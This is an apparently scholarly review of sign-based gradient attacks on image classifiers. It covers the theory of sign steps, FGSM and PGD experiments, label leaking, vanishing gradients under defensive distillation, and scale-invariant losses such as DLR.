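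Whether this matters to an attacker depends on ε. Take (1.5, 0.5) as the original image and ignore the usual range of pixel values. For any ε up to 0.5, the allowed region extends no further than the kink, and sign steps end at its best point. With ε = 1, the best point is (0.5, 0.5), where f is 0.5, but sign steps still can't get below 1. (This adaptation to an attack is not in the paper.)

Karimireddy and colleagues also give a smooth example, a least-squares problem in which signSGD uses the gradient of one randomly chosen data point at a time. They generalise it to any problem where all the data points have the same pattern of signs, or its exact reverse. SignSGD can then move along only one line, which usually misses the minimum. An attacker's sign steps against a two-class linear classifier also stay on one line, since the input gradient is always a multiple of the weight vector w,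 but this does no harm because FGSM is exact for such a classifier.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that signSGD does converge under more favourable conditions, such as a smooth function with Gaussian noise or a very large batch of data, so these failures don't show that sign steps fail in general. The noisy examples don't apply to an ordinary white-box attack, which computes the exact gradient of a fixed network. They are more relevant when a defence injects random noise into the network. The example with the kink is relevant to the many networks whose units also have kinks.

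The proposed remedy, error feedback, stores what the sign function discards and adds it to the next gradient. It also scales each sign step by the average absolute entry of the vector being compressed. For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), the first step moves every value by 1.15 times the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same, the second step moves the last two values in the opposite direction, because the first moved them further than a full gradient step would have. Over many steps, the method follows the full gradient, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it matches the convergence rate of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. But in an attack with an ℓ∞ limit on a nearly linear loss, reversing those two movements would make the loss increase less. The proof also assumes there is no such limit.

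### Steps that do not shrink

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain the instability of sign attacks by rewriting the sign step as a gradient step. Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, the update for pixel i is

xᵢ + α·sign(gᵢ) = xᵢ + (α/|gᵢ|)·gᵢ

In this form, each pixel has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. With α = 1/255, the step size is about 0.2 for a gradient entry of 0.02 and about 20 for an entry of 0.0002. The step size grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero near a peak of the loss. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes to decrease, so Tao and colleagues make each pixel's step size decrease over time.

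Each step still moves the pixel by only α, which limits the error in simple cases. Suppose one pixel affects the loss independently of the others, and the loss is a parabola in that pixel with its peak inside the allowed range. Sign steps eventually move back and forth across the peak, staying within α of it. If α = ε/10, the loss is then below its peak by at most 1% of the drop between the peak and a point ε away. Sign steps do worse in the example with the kink because its two coordinates interact.

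Many pixels may have no such peak within reach. If raising a pixel's value increases the loss all the way to the ℓ∞ limit, the best value is the limit, where the pixel's gradient entry need not be close to zero. Repeated sign steps push the pixel to the limit, and clipping holds it there. Tao and colleagues' explanation therefore matters most for pixels whose best value lies strictly inside the allowed range.

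### When curvature favours the sign

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, compare sign steps with gradient steps on smooth functions. They use a smoothness constant L, which bounds the error of the linearised function by ½L times the squared length of the step. L depends on the norm used to measure that length. The constant for sign steps, L∞, is never smaller than the constant for gradient steps, L₂, and can be up to D times as large. But sign steps also gain at least as much per unit of step length, since ‖g‖₁ is at least ‖g‖₂.

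These quantities lead to a rough test. If each method uses the step length with the best guaranteed gain, the sign step is sure to gain ‖g‖₁²/(2L∞) and the gradient step ‖g‖₂²/(2L₂). The sign step has the better guarantee when

D·cos²θ > L∞/L₂

where θ is the angle from Cheng and colleagues' objection. For the four-value example, the left side is 2.06.

The right side depends on how the curvature lines up with the pixels. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in the three directions perpendicular to it, so that L₂ is 100. If the high-curvature direction changes only one pixel, L∞ is 103, the ratio is 1.03 and the sign step is better. If it changes all four pixels equally, L∞ is 400, the ratio is 4 and the gradient step is better.

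Balles and colleagues cite evidence that curvature in neural networks is partly concentrated on individual coordinates, which favours sign methods, but this evidence concerns curvature with respect to the weights during training. Curvature with respect to the image could be less favourable, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same edge or texture. The test also compares worst cases and ignores ε and clipping.

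### Step sizes that tend to zero

As α shrinks and T grows, the jagged path of an attack approaches a continuous curve called a gradient flow. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves a result of this kind for I-FGSM. On the limiting curve, no pixel moves faster than one unit per unit of time, and the loss rises as fast as that limit allows, at a rate of ‖g‖₁. The curve therefore follows steepest ascent in the ℓ∞ norm.

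The proof assumes that the loss gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Up to time ε, no pixel can have moved further than ε, so clipping has no effect. For longer runs, Weigand and colleagues first show that a sign step followed by clipping gives the best point for the linearised loss within both the step limit and the total limit. This result depends on using ℓ∞ for both limits. Under an ℓ2 limit, taking the best step and then projecting back to the allowed region can miss the best point.

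The convergence holds only along a subsequence. Some series of ever smaller step sizes gives paths that approach a steepest-ascent curve, but another series might approach a different curve, because several can exist. For example, if the loss depends on only one of two pixels, the other can move or stay still without affecting how fast the loss rises. The theorem also does not guarantee that a curve leads to the highest loss in the allowed region.

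The smoothness assumption excludes Karimireddy's kinked function, on which sign steps stay stuck however small they are. If the kink is rounded off so that the slope of |x₁ − x₂| passes smoothly from −1 to 1 as x₁ − x₂ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, there is a narrow band in which both gradient entries are positive. Sign steps with α below 0.005 are too short to jump over this band, and once inside it, they lower both coordinates and move toward the minimum. Larger steps can keep jumping across. These results come from a direct calculation for the function above. How small α must be therefore depends on how sharply the gradient changes.

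For the function ½x², starting at x = 1, the sign flow moves at constant speed, reaches the minimum at time 1 and stops. Ordinary gradient flow slows down as the gradient shrinks and never reaches the minimum. With discrete sign steps of 0.3, x moves to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2.

*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for the flow to reach the optimal value in finite time. Half the squared dual norm of the gradient must be at least μ times the gap between the current and optimal values, for some positive μ. The flow then arrives by time √(2Δ/μ), where Δ is the initial gap. For ½x², with μ = 1 and Δ = ½, this bound is 1. The condition rules out local optima that aren't global, so it is a strong assumption for a neural network.

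They also study what happens when a gradient entry changes sign. In one of their examples, the function is x₂ + (x₂ − ax₁)², and the first gradient entry is zero on the line x₂ = ax₁. Near the origin, the sign flow crosses this line if a is less than 1 and slides along it if a is greater than 1. For a = 2, x₁ changes at half the speed of x₂ during the slide.

Finite sign steps can't move x₁ at half speed, so they zigzag across the line. For a = 2, x₁ moves down three times for every time it moves up, while x₂ moves down at every step, so x₁ moves at half speed on average. Repeated sign steps can therefore reproduce intermediate speeds that a single sign step can't, but they oscillate by an amount that depends on α. Leplat and colleagues propose shortening a coordinate's step after its gradient entry has changed sign twice in a row.

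### Clipping as part of the mapping

An attack that uses the raw gradient can end up taking sign steps. Yuan and colleagues multiply the gradient by a scaling factor and clip the result to the ℓ∞ limit. For a single step with step size α, the change to pixel i is αgᵢ clipped to [−ε, ε]. Once α exceeds ε/|gᵢ|, that change is at its limit. As α grows, every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry reaches its limit, and the clipped step becomes ε·sign(g).

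The following calculation shows the transition for g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1.

| Step size α | Change after clipping | Linearised gain | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.03, −0.01, 0.005, 0.001) | 0.103 | 1 |
| 0.033 | (0.1, −0.033, 0.017, 0.003) | 0.342 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.05, 0.01) | 0.426 | 0.885 |
| 0.2 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.02) | 0.452 | 0.809 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.460 | 0.718 |

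The gain keeps rising as the angle between the step and the gradient grows. Step size and clipping together act as a mapping function that keeps the proportions between small gradient entries but not between large ones.

Changes accumulate over several steps, so a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit once α times the sum of its gradient entries reaches ε, but a pixel whose gradient changes sign may settle at an intermediate value. A long raw-gradient attack can therefore resemble a sign attack where the gradient's sign stays constant and differ from it mainly where the sign changes, because curvature matters there.

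Because raw-gradient steps scale with the loss, the same α and ε can leave one image almost unchanged and move another by almost a full sign step. A comparison of sign and raw-gradient steps therefore needs to include α, the typical gradient size and the share of pixels that end at the ε limit.

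## One-step experiments on a known model

In the earliest FGSM experiments, the attacker knew the network's parameters and took a single step. Researchers now evaluate defences with multi-step attacks, but one-step results are easier to interpret because the attacker chooses only the loss, the mapping G and the attack strength ε.

### Error rates on digits and small photographs

Goodfellow and colleagues reported classifiers' error rates under FGSM at one value of ε for each dataset. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

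These two values of ε are on different scales. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. The MNIST value corresponds to a change of 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and his co-authors justify it by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after the change.

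FGSM was less effective against a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. The network's error rate on the adversarial MNIST images was 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their view that linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable.

These tests show that sign steps of this size work, but not that they work better than the alternatives, because none of the tests compares the sign mapping with another mapping under the same limit. For one image of a 4, the paper also plots how ε affects the network's logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The logits changed in nearly straight segments as ε grew, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε.

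### Accuracy on ImageNet as ε grows

Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. Even the smallest steps halved the share of images for which the network's first choice was correct. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. Noise that large makes the image unrecognisable to people too, so the final drop is only weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness.

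In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) give exact figures and also test a targeted version of FGSM, which steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 models without adversarial training.

| One-step attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
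| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Sign step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

The two rows come from separate training runs of different lengths, so they can be compared only roughly. In the first row, making ε eight times as large lowers accuracy by only 4 points. In the second, accuracy rises by 2.3 points between ε = 8 and ε = 16. On 50,000 images, that is a net gain of about 1,150 correct answers, far more than sampling error would produce. A deeper version of the network showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 30.0% to 31.6%.

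### Why a larger step can do less damage

The region an attacker can search grows with ε and always contains the smaller regions, so the highest loss in it can't fall as ε increases. But FGSM computes one direction at the original image and moves as far in that direction as ε allows, instead of searching the region, so it can go past a point where the loss peaks.

If the loss along that line changes by aε − bε², with a and b positive, it peaks at ε = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at ε = a/b. An image might be misclassified only for ε between 3 and 10, in which case FGSM succeeds with ε = 4 and 8 but fails with 2 and 16. Each increase in ε makes the attack succeed on some new images and fail on some that it fooled at a smaller ε, and the accuracy figure shows only the net effect.

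An attacker can avoid the problem by trying several smaller step sizes along the same line and keeping any that succeeds, much as Foolbox does when it searches for the smallest successful ε. As long as a larger limit only adds to the step sizes tried, the success rate can't fall.

### Label leaking

Some adversarially trained models classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% of attacked images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8.

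Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. During training, the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

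The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared when they tested with multi-step attacks, presumably because the resulting changes are more varied and harder to predict.

Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" and found leaking too. At ε = 0.3, it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because this was too few to offset the errors the attack caused.

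High accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence that a model trained on FGSM examples is robust. Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the gradient from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. On an ordinary model, both labels give the same attack for every image the model initially classifies correctly.

### Three norms on Atari games

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran the one-step experiment that compares norms most carefully. They attacked policies, which are networks that choose an action from what is on the screen. They trained the policies on four Atari games with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. Each policy's input was the last four frames as 84 by 84 greyscale images, a total of 28,224 values between 0 and 1. They measured an attack's success by the drop in the average score over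 ten runs.

A game has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues treated the action that the policy ranked highest as the correct one. DQN's policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and a tiny change to the screen rarely alters that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For DQN, they therefore computed the gradient from a softmax over the estimated values, but left the policy unchanged.

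For an input with d values, the ℓ∞ limit is ε, the ℓ2 limit is ε√d and the ℓ1 limit is εd. A sign step of size ε reaches all three limits exactly, as in the earlier four-value example. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ2 limit is 0.168 and the ℓ1 limit is 28.2, enough to turn 28 black pixels white.

In many cases, a sign step with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more, even though the change is too small to store in an 8-bit image. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most. In one Pong example, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

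This ranking largely results from how Huang and colleagues matched the limits. Any change that meets the ℓ∞ limit also meets the ℓ2 limit, and any change that meets the ℓ2 limit also meets the ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore make every change the other two can, and more, so its best step on the linearised loss is always at least as good as theirs. The experiment suggests that this prediction carries over to real networks. It doesn't show that changing a few pixels is more effective at equal visibility, and Huang and colleagues suggest the ℓ1 attack only where the change need not be imperceptible.

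The appendix of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* has a less careful comparison. One of its attacks divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length and multiplies the result by the same ε as FGSM. Inception v3's input has 268,203 values (299 by 299 pixels in three colours), so FGSM's step is about 518 times as long in ℓ2. Any difference in the attacks' results would mostly reflect this difference in length.

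### The sign and the raw gradient at the same multiplier

In *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient*, Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020) compared x + ε·sign(g) with x + εg. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-18, on several sets of small images and attacked them with ε from 0.05 to 0.30. The table gives the accuracy at both ends of that range.

| Model and dataset | Clean images | Sign, ε = 0.05 | Raw gradient, ε = 0.05 | Sign, ε = 0.30 | Raw gradient, ε = 0.30 |
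|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.23% | 84.58% | 96.95% | 7.30% | 95.18% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54% | 0.20% | 42.70% | 0.00% | 26.39% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.35% | 95.98% | 98.10% | 5.99% | 73.65% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43% | 1.94% | 4.00% | 3.15% | 3.01% |

Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that the raw gradient is a successful attack with the important advantage that people can't see its noise. But they compared methods at the same multiplier ε, not at the same size of change. The size of a raw-gradient step also depends on the model and the image, as in the earlier example of a loss multiplied by 1,000.

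Step size alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In a linear classifier for two classes with 3,072 weights, each either 0.02 or −0.02, the gradient and its sign point in exactly the same direction. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the attacker has to move the score by about 2.2 to change the prediction. With ε = 0.05, the sign step moves it by 3.07 and succeeds. Each entry of the gradient is only 0.002 in absolute value, so the raw-gradient step moves the score by 0.006 and fails. The raw-gradient step would need a multiplier 500 times as large to match the sign step.

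Several results suggest that the gradient's size is the main problem in the real networks too. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the raw gradient almost matches the sign at ε = 0.10, with an accuracy of 2.70% against 2.43%, and slightly beats it at ε = 0.15, so its direction was clearly good enough there. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.9 cut AlexNet's accuracy under the raw-gradient attack from 72.13% to 24.22%. The raw gradient does worst on MNIST, where the models are most accurate and probably most confident, and confident predictions have small cross-entropy gradients.

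To measure exactly how much of the failure is due to size, Agarwal and colleagues would have needed a third attack that scaled the raw gradient up to the length of the sign step.

The raw gradient's advantage in visibility is also doubtful. The smallest sign step in the experiment is 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, and it reduced AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. On ImageNet, a step of 2 was enough to halve Inception v3's accuracy, so a much smaller sign step on CIFAR-10 might have done as much damage as the raw gradient while being just as hard to see.

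### Moving images against the gradient

Agarwal and colleagues also reversed the attack. They subtracted the step from clean images that a model misclassified, using x − ε·sign(g) or x − εg, to lower the loss for the correct label. AlexNet's error rate fell from 36.46% to 4.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.37% to 1.75% on Fashion-MNIST.

This procedure, which they call a defence, needs the correct label to compute the gradient, and a deployed classifier doesn't have that label. Using the predicted label instead would usually make the model more confident in its mistake. The procedure is a targeted attack whose target is the correct label. It shows that small steps can push a network towards the correct label as well as a wrong one.

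On MNIST, the raw gradient needed a multiplier of 1.0 or 1.5 to match the sign's result at 0.5. This gap is much smaller than in the attacks on the same dataset, where the raw gradient with ε = 0.30 barely affected AlexNet. One likely reason is that the correct class has a low probability on misclassified images, which makes the cross-entropy gradient larger.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

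Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

g = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i

where z_i is the logit for class i, p_i is its probability, y is the correct class, and the sum covers the other classes. When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

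With two classes, the loss gradient is 1 − p_y times the gradient of the wrong logit minus the correct one. The factor 1 − p_y depends only on the gap between the logits. The table shows a pixel where the gradient of the logit difference is 1, with ε = 8. Its values are for a program that stores the factor in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

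| Gap between the logits | Factor 1 − p_y | Raw-gradient step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00036 | 8 |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, stored as 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the gradient shrinks, its raw value becomes useless for the attack long before its sign does. Once the gradient rounds to zero, though, FGSM returns the original image, and the model appears as accurate under attack as on clean images.

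Rounding can also give a pixel's gradient the wrong sign. At a gap of 30, p_y differs from 1 by too little for single precision to represent, so a program that computes p_y − 1 directly gets zero. The gradient then loses the correct class's term but keeps the tiny term for the wrong class. If brightening a pixel raises the correct logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1, the attacker should darken it, but the truncated gradient is positive, so the sign step brightens it by the full ε.

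### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and others proposed in 2015, is the best-known defence that owed its success to large logits. The defender trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs with T = 1.

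*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why this hides the gradient. To make confident predictions despite the division by T, the network learns logits about T times as large, and they stay large when the division is removed. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a network distilled with T = 100.

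In a three-class example, logits of (120, 10, 0) become (1.2, 0.1, 0) at T = 100, which gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.20 and 0.18. At T = 1, the probabilities of both wrong classes are too small for single precision, so the gradient is zero. An attacker who knows the model can divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. The prediction stays the same because the largest logit is still the largest.

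Carlini and Wagner used this division in a targeted attack that changes as few pixels as possible. The original attack succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network, while their version succeeded on 96.4% and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on an undistilled network succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation added no real protection.

Large logits had defeated the original attack in a different way. It used the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, but it gave equal weight to changes that hardly affect the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradients of the probabilities, which did vanish, and dividing by T restored them. They also made a smaller change to how the attack selects pixels, so the division doesn't account for the whole improvement. Gradients also vanish in FGSM with cross-entropy, a different attack,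 when the probabilities round to 0 and 1.

With two classes, dividing the logits only rescales g, so the signs stay the same. With three or more, it also changes how much each wrong class contributes. In the example, an exact gradient at T = 1 would push almost entirely towards the second class, whereas at T = 100 the second and third classes have nearly equal weight. The sign step can therefore differ between the two temperatures even without rounding error.

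### Losses that don't depend on the scale of the logits

An evaluator who doesn't know T can use a loss that is unaffected by it. Croce and Hein showed the need for such a loss on neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that rescaling the logits noticeably lowered the measured robustness of a defence that gives training images different weights.

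Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all of them cancels out, so neither changes the loss. For example, if the first class is correct, the logits (120, 10, 0) and (1.2, 0.1, 0) both give a loss of −110/120 = −1.1/1.2 ≈ −0.92. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. The formula needs at least three classes.

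Croce and Hein tested the DLR loss on 43 defended models in multi-step attacks. With the best-performing version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. The older C&W loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, without DLR's denominator, did about as well on average, at 50.42%. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the C&W gradient 100 times as large, but this doesn't change a sign step. For sign attacks, both losses therefore help mainly by avoiding the softmax. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because C&W did much worse on a few models, but with sign steps the scale of the logits is unlikely to be the reason.

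Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits for each image at each step. They divide all the logits by the gap between the largest two, so the new gap is always 1, and they treat the original gap as a constant when computing the gradient. For example, logits of (120, 10, 0) become about (1.09, 0.09, 0), which give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Unlike C&W and DLR, which use only two or three logits, this loss uses all of them.

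Rescaling the loss makes FGSM much stronger when the gradients have vanished. On a CIFAR-10 model attacked with ε = 0.031, accuracy under FGSM was 79.83% with ordinary cross-entropy and 49.76% with the rescaled version. The mapping, ε and number of steps were the same, so the 30-point difference is due to the loss alone. With 100-step PGD, rescaling lowered accuracy from 79.79% to 40.06%. The results are captioned as being for a defence called TRADES, but they match the numbers for neural level sets elsewhere in the paper, so the captions of two tables are probably swapped. Neural level sets has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, so ordinary FGSM barely reduced it.

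In the same paper's main comparison, the C&W loss reduced the accuracy of neural level sets to 40.07%, almost the same as the rescaled loss, while DLR reduced it only to 45.10%. Avoiding the vanishing softmax gradient was therefore enough on this model, and strict scale invariance did not help.

Rescaling makes much less difference on models with ordinary logits. In TRADES, the gap between the top two logits stays below about 10, while Yu and Xu calculate that single precision fails at a gap of 103. Rescaling lowered TRADES's accuracy under 100-step PGD only from 55.21% to 53.22%. Yu and Xu attribute this drop to smaller rounding errors in the attack, which they find are lowest when the gap is about 1.

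Their test of number formats casts doubt on that explanation. They repeated the attack in half, single and double precision, which carry about 3, 7 and 16 significant digits. The point at which the gradient vanished changed with precision, but the results otherwise followed a similar pattern, and accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. If rounding errors were responsible, double precision should have removed most of the problem. More likely, rescaling changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes, as in the distillation example. A large gap puts almost all the weight on the runner-up class, while a very small one spreads it nearly evenly, including to classes the attacker has little chance of reaching.

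## Multi-step experiments on a known model

On an exactly linear loss, repeated sign steps end at the best point within an ℓ∞ limit, so another mapping can do better on a known model only by exploiting curvature. Experiments on real networks show roughly how much better. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct ones, comparing three attacks that differ in whether they take the sign of the gradient and in what they clip.

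### Three ways to build up a perturbation

Each attack keeps a running perturbation δ and computes the gradient g at the image x + clip(δ), which keeps every change within ε.

| Attack | Update to the running perturbation |
|---|---|
| Sign PGD | δ ← clip(δ) + α·sign(g) |
| Raw PGD | δ ← clip(δ) + αg |
| Raw gradient descent (RGD) | δ ← δ + αg |

RGD leaves the running total unclipped. It clips a copy, computes the next gradient there, and outputs the clipped copy after the last step.

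The example below has two pixels, a limit of ε = 8, and a step size of 4 for sign PGD and 1 for the other two attacks. All three receive the same gradients, although in a real attack each would compute its own.

| Step | Gradient | Sign PGD | Raw PGD | RGD, running total | RGD, clipped copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (4, 4) | (8, 2) | (10, 2) | (8, 2) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (8, 8) | (8, 4) | (16, 4) | (8, 4) |
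| 3 | (−5, 2) | (4, 8) | (3, 6) | (11, 6) | (8, 6) |
| 4 | (−5, 2) | (0, 8) | (−2, 8) | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |

In raw PGD, clipping removes 2 units from the first pixel at step 1 and another 6 at step 2. Raw PGD discards these 8 units, so when the gradient turns to −5, the pixel drops to 3. RGD keeps them in its total, which falls from 16 to 11, so the pixel stays at its limit. If the gradient stays negative, RGD lowers the pixel one step later than raw PGD. This delay helps if the reversal is brief, but otherwise it slows the attack.

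With a very large α, clipping turns raw steps into sign steps. Raw PGD then becomes sign PGD with α = 2ε, while RGD takes the sign of the sum of all gradients so far. RGD's accumulation of past gradients may therefore matter as much as its use of gradient sizes. A fourth attack that adds up sign steps without clipping the total would separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues did not run one.

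### Seven steps against a CIFAR-10 classifier

In their main test, they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with seven steps at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy and the share of pixel values that had changed by the full ε.

| Step | Accuracy, sign PGD | Accuracy, raw PGD | Accuracy, RGD | At limit, sign PGD | At limit, raw PGD | At limit, RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
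| 2 | 52.80% | 50.36% | 47.58% | 52.5% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 43.84% | 44.98% | 43.40% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

RGD is the strongest attack by the final step, but it beats sign PGD by only 0.31 points, or 31 of the 10,000 test images. Raw PGD trails sign PGD by 1.35 points. Dropping the sign alone therefore weakens the attack, but also leaving the total perturbation unclipped slightly more than offsets that loss.

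RGD's much larger lead in the first steps comes largely from the settings. Raw PGD and RGD both start from the original image, so their first step follows the same formula, and their 3.1-point gap at step 1 can only come from different values of α. Sign PGD starts from a random point, and Yang and colleagues' example code gives it an α of 0.02, about two thirds of ε. From a uniformly random start, a step of that length takes 32% of pixels to their limit whatever the model is, which matches the measured 31.7%. An attacker with only one sign step would start at the original image and use the full ε, as FGSM does. By the seventh step, the starting point hardly matters. Switching between a random and a zero start changed none of the three accuracies by more than 0.16 points.

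The share of pixels at the limit is a poor measure of an attack's strength. RGD beat sign PGD even though its share was 16 percentage points lower. A pixel can be short of its limit because its best value lies inside the range, or because its gradient was too small to move it. Yang and colleagues found many pixels of the second kind in raw PGD, with perturbations still near zero after seven steps.

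### A bound on the gain from each step

Yang and colleagues explain sign PGD's advantage over raw PGD with a theorem about a small network. It has one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs, output weights w₁ and hidden-layer weights W₂, and its loss is half the squared error. If a step changes the clipped perturbation by Δ, then

new loss − old loss ≤ (√2/2) · |w₁|ᵀ|W₂||Δ| · (√new loss + √old loss)

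The inequality is an upper bound on the gain, so it does not establish their conclusion that an attack gains more from a step when the step is large and the loss is already high. A larger step raises the bound without guaranteeing any gain, and a step that lowers the loss also satisfies the inequality.

Dividing both sides of the bound by the sum of the two square roots shows that the error, the absolute difference between the network's output and the right answer, can grow by at most |w₁|ᵀ|W₂||Δ|. This limit holds for every mapping, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

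Their own measurements fit the explanation badly. At the seventh step, the average change per pixel value was 0.0032 for sign PGD, 0.0048 for raw PGD and 0.0017 for RGD. Raw PGD made the largest changes from the fourth step onwards but gained the least from them in the end, while RGD made the smallest changes and stayed ahead. The two-pixel example suggests a simpler explanation, that raw PGD does poorly because it keeps pulling strongly supported pixels away from their limits.

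### Larger limits, more models and more steps

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 tests on 12 robust models, several of them at two perturbation limits (ε). RGD lowered average accuracy more than sign PGD in 17 tests and tied in two. The same four CIFAR-10 models appear at both limits, which makes the effect of ε easy to see.

| CIFAR-10 model | Sign PGD, 8/255 | RGD, 8/255 | Sign PGD, 16/255 | Raw PGD, 16/255 | RGD, 16/255 |
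|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28 | 52.64% | 52.56% | 37.53% | 40.93% | 37.19% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 47.45% | 47.31% | 13.32% | 14.98% | 12.99% |
| ResNet-18 (Addepalli and others) | 57.06% | 57.03% | 25.57% | 25.87% | 25.27% |
| ResNet-18 (Engstrom and others) | 43.23% | 42.87% | 14.19% | 19.11% | 13.37% |

RGD's average lead is 0.15 points at 8/255 and 0.45 points at 16/255. This increase would be expected if the advantage comes from curvature, since the linearised loss becomes less accurate as ε grows. The largest lead in any test was 1.15 points, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255. Raw PGD also did better than sign PGD there and in three of the five CIFAR-100 tests, so taking the sign isn't always better, even when the attack clips after every step.

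Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 5, 10 and 20 steps at ε = 16/255. With more steps, sign PGD caught up with RGD, while raw PGD improved little. They recommend RGD mainly for attacks with few steps.

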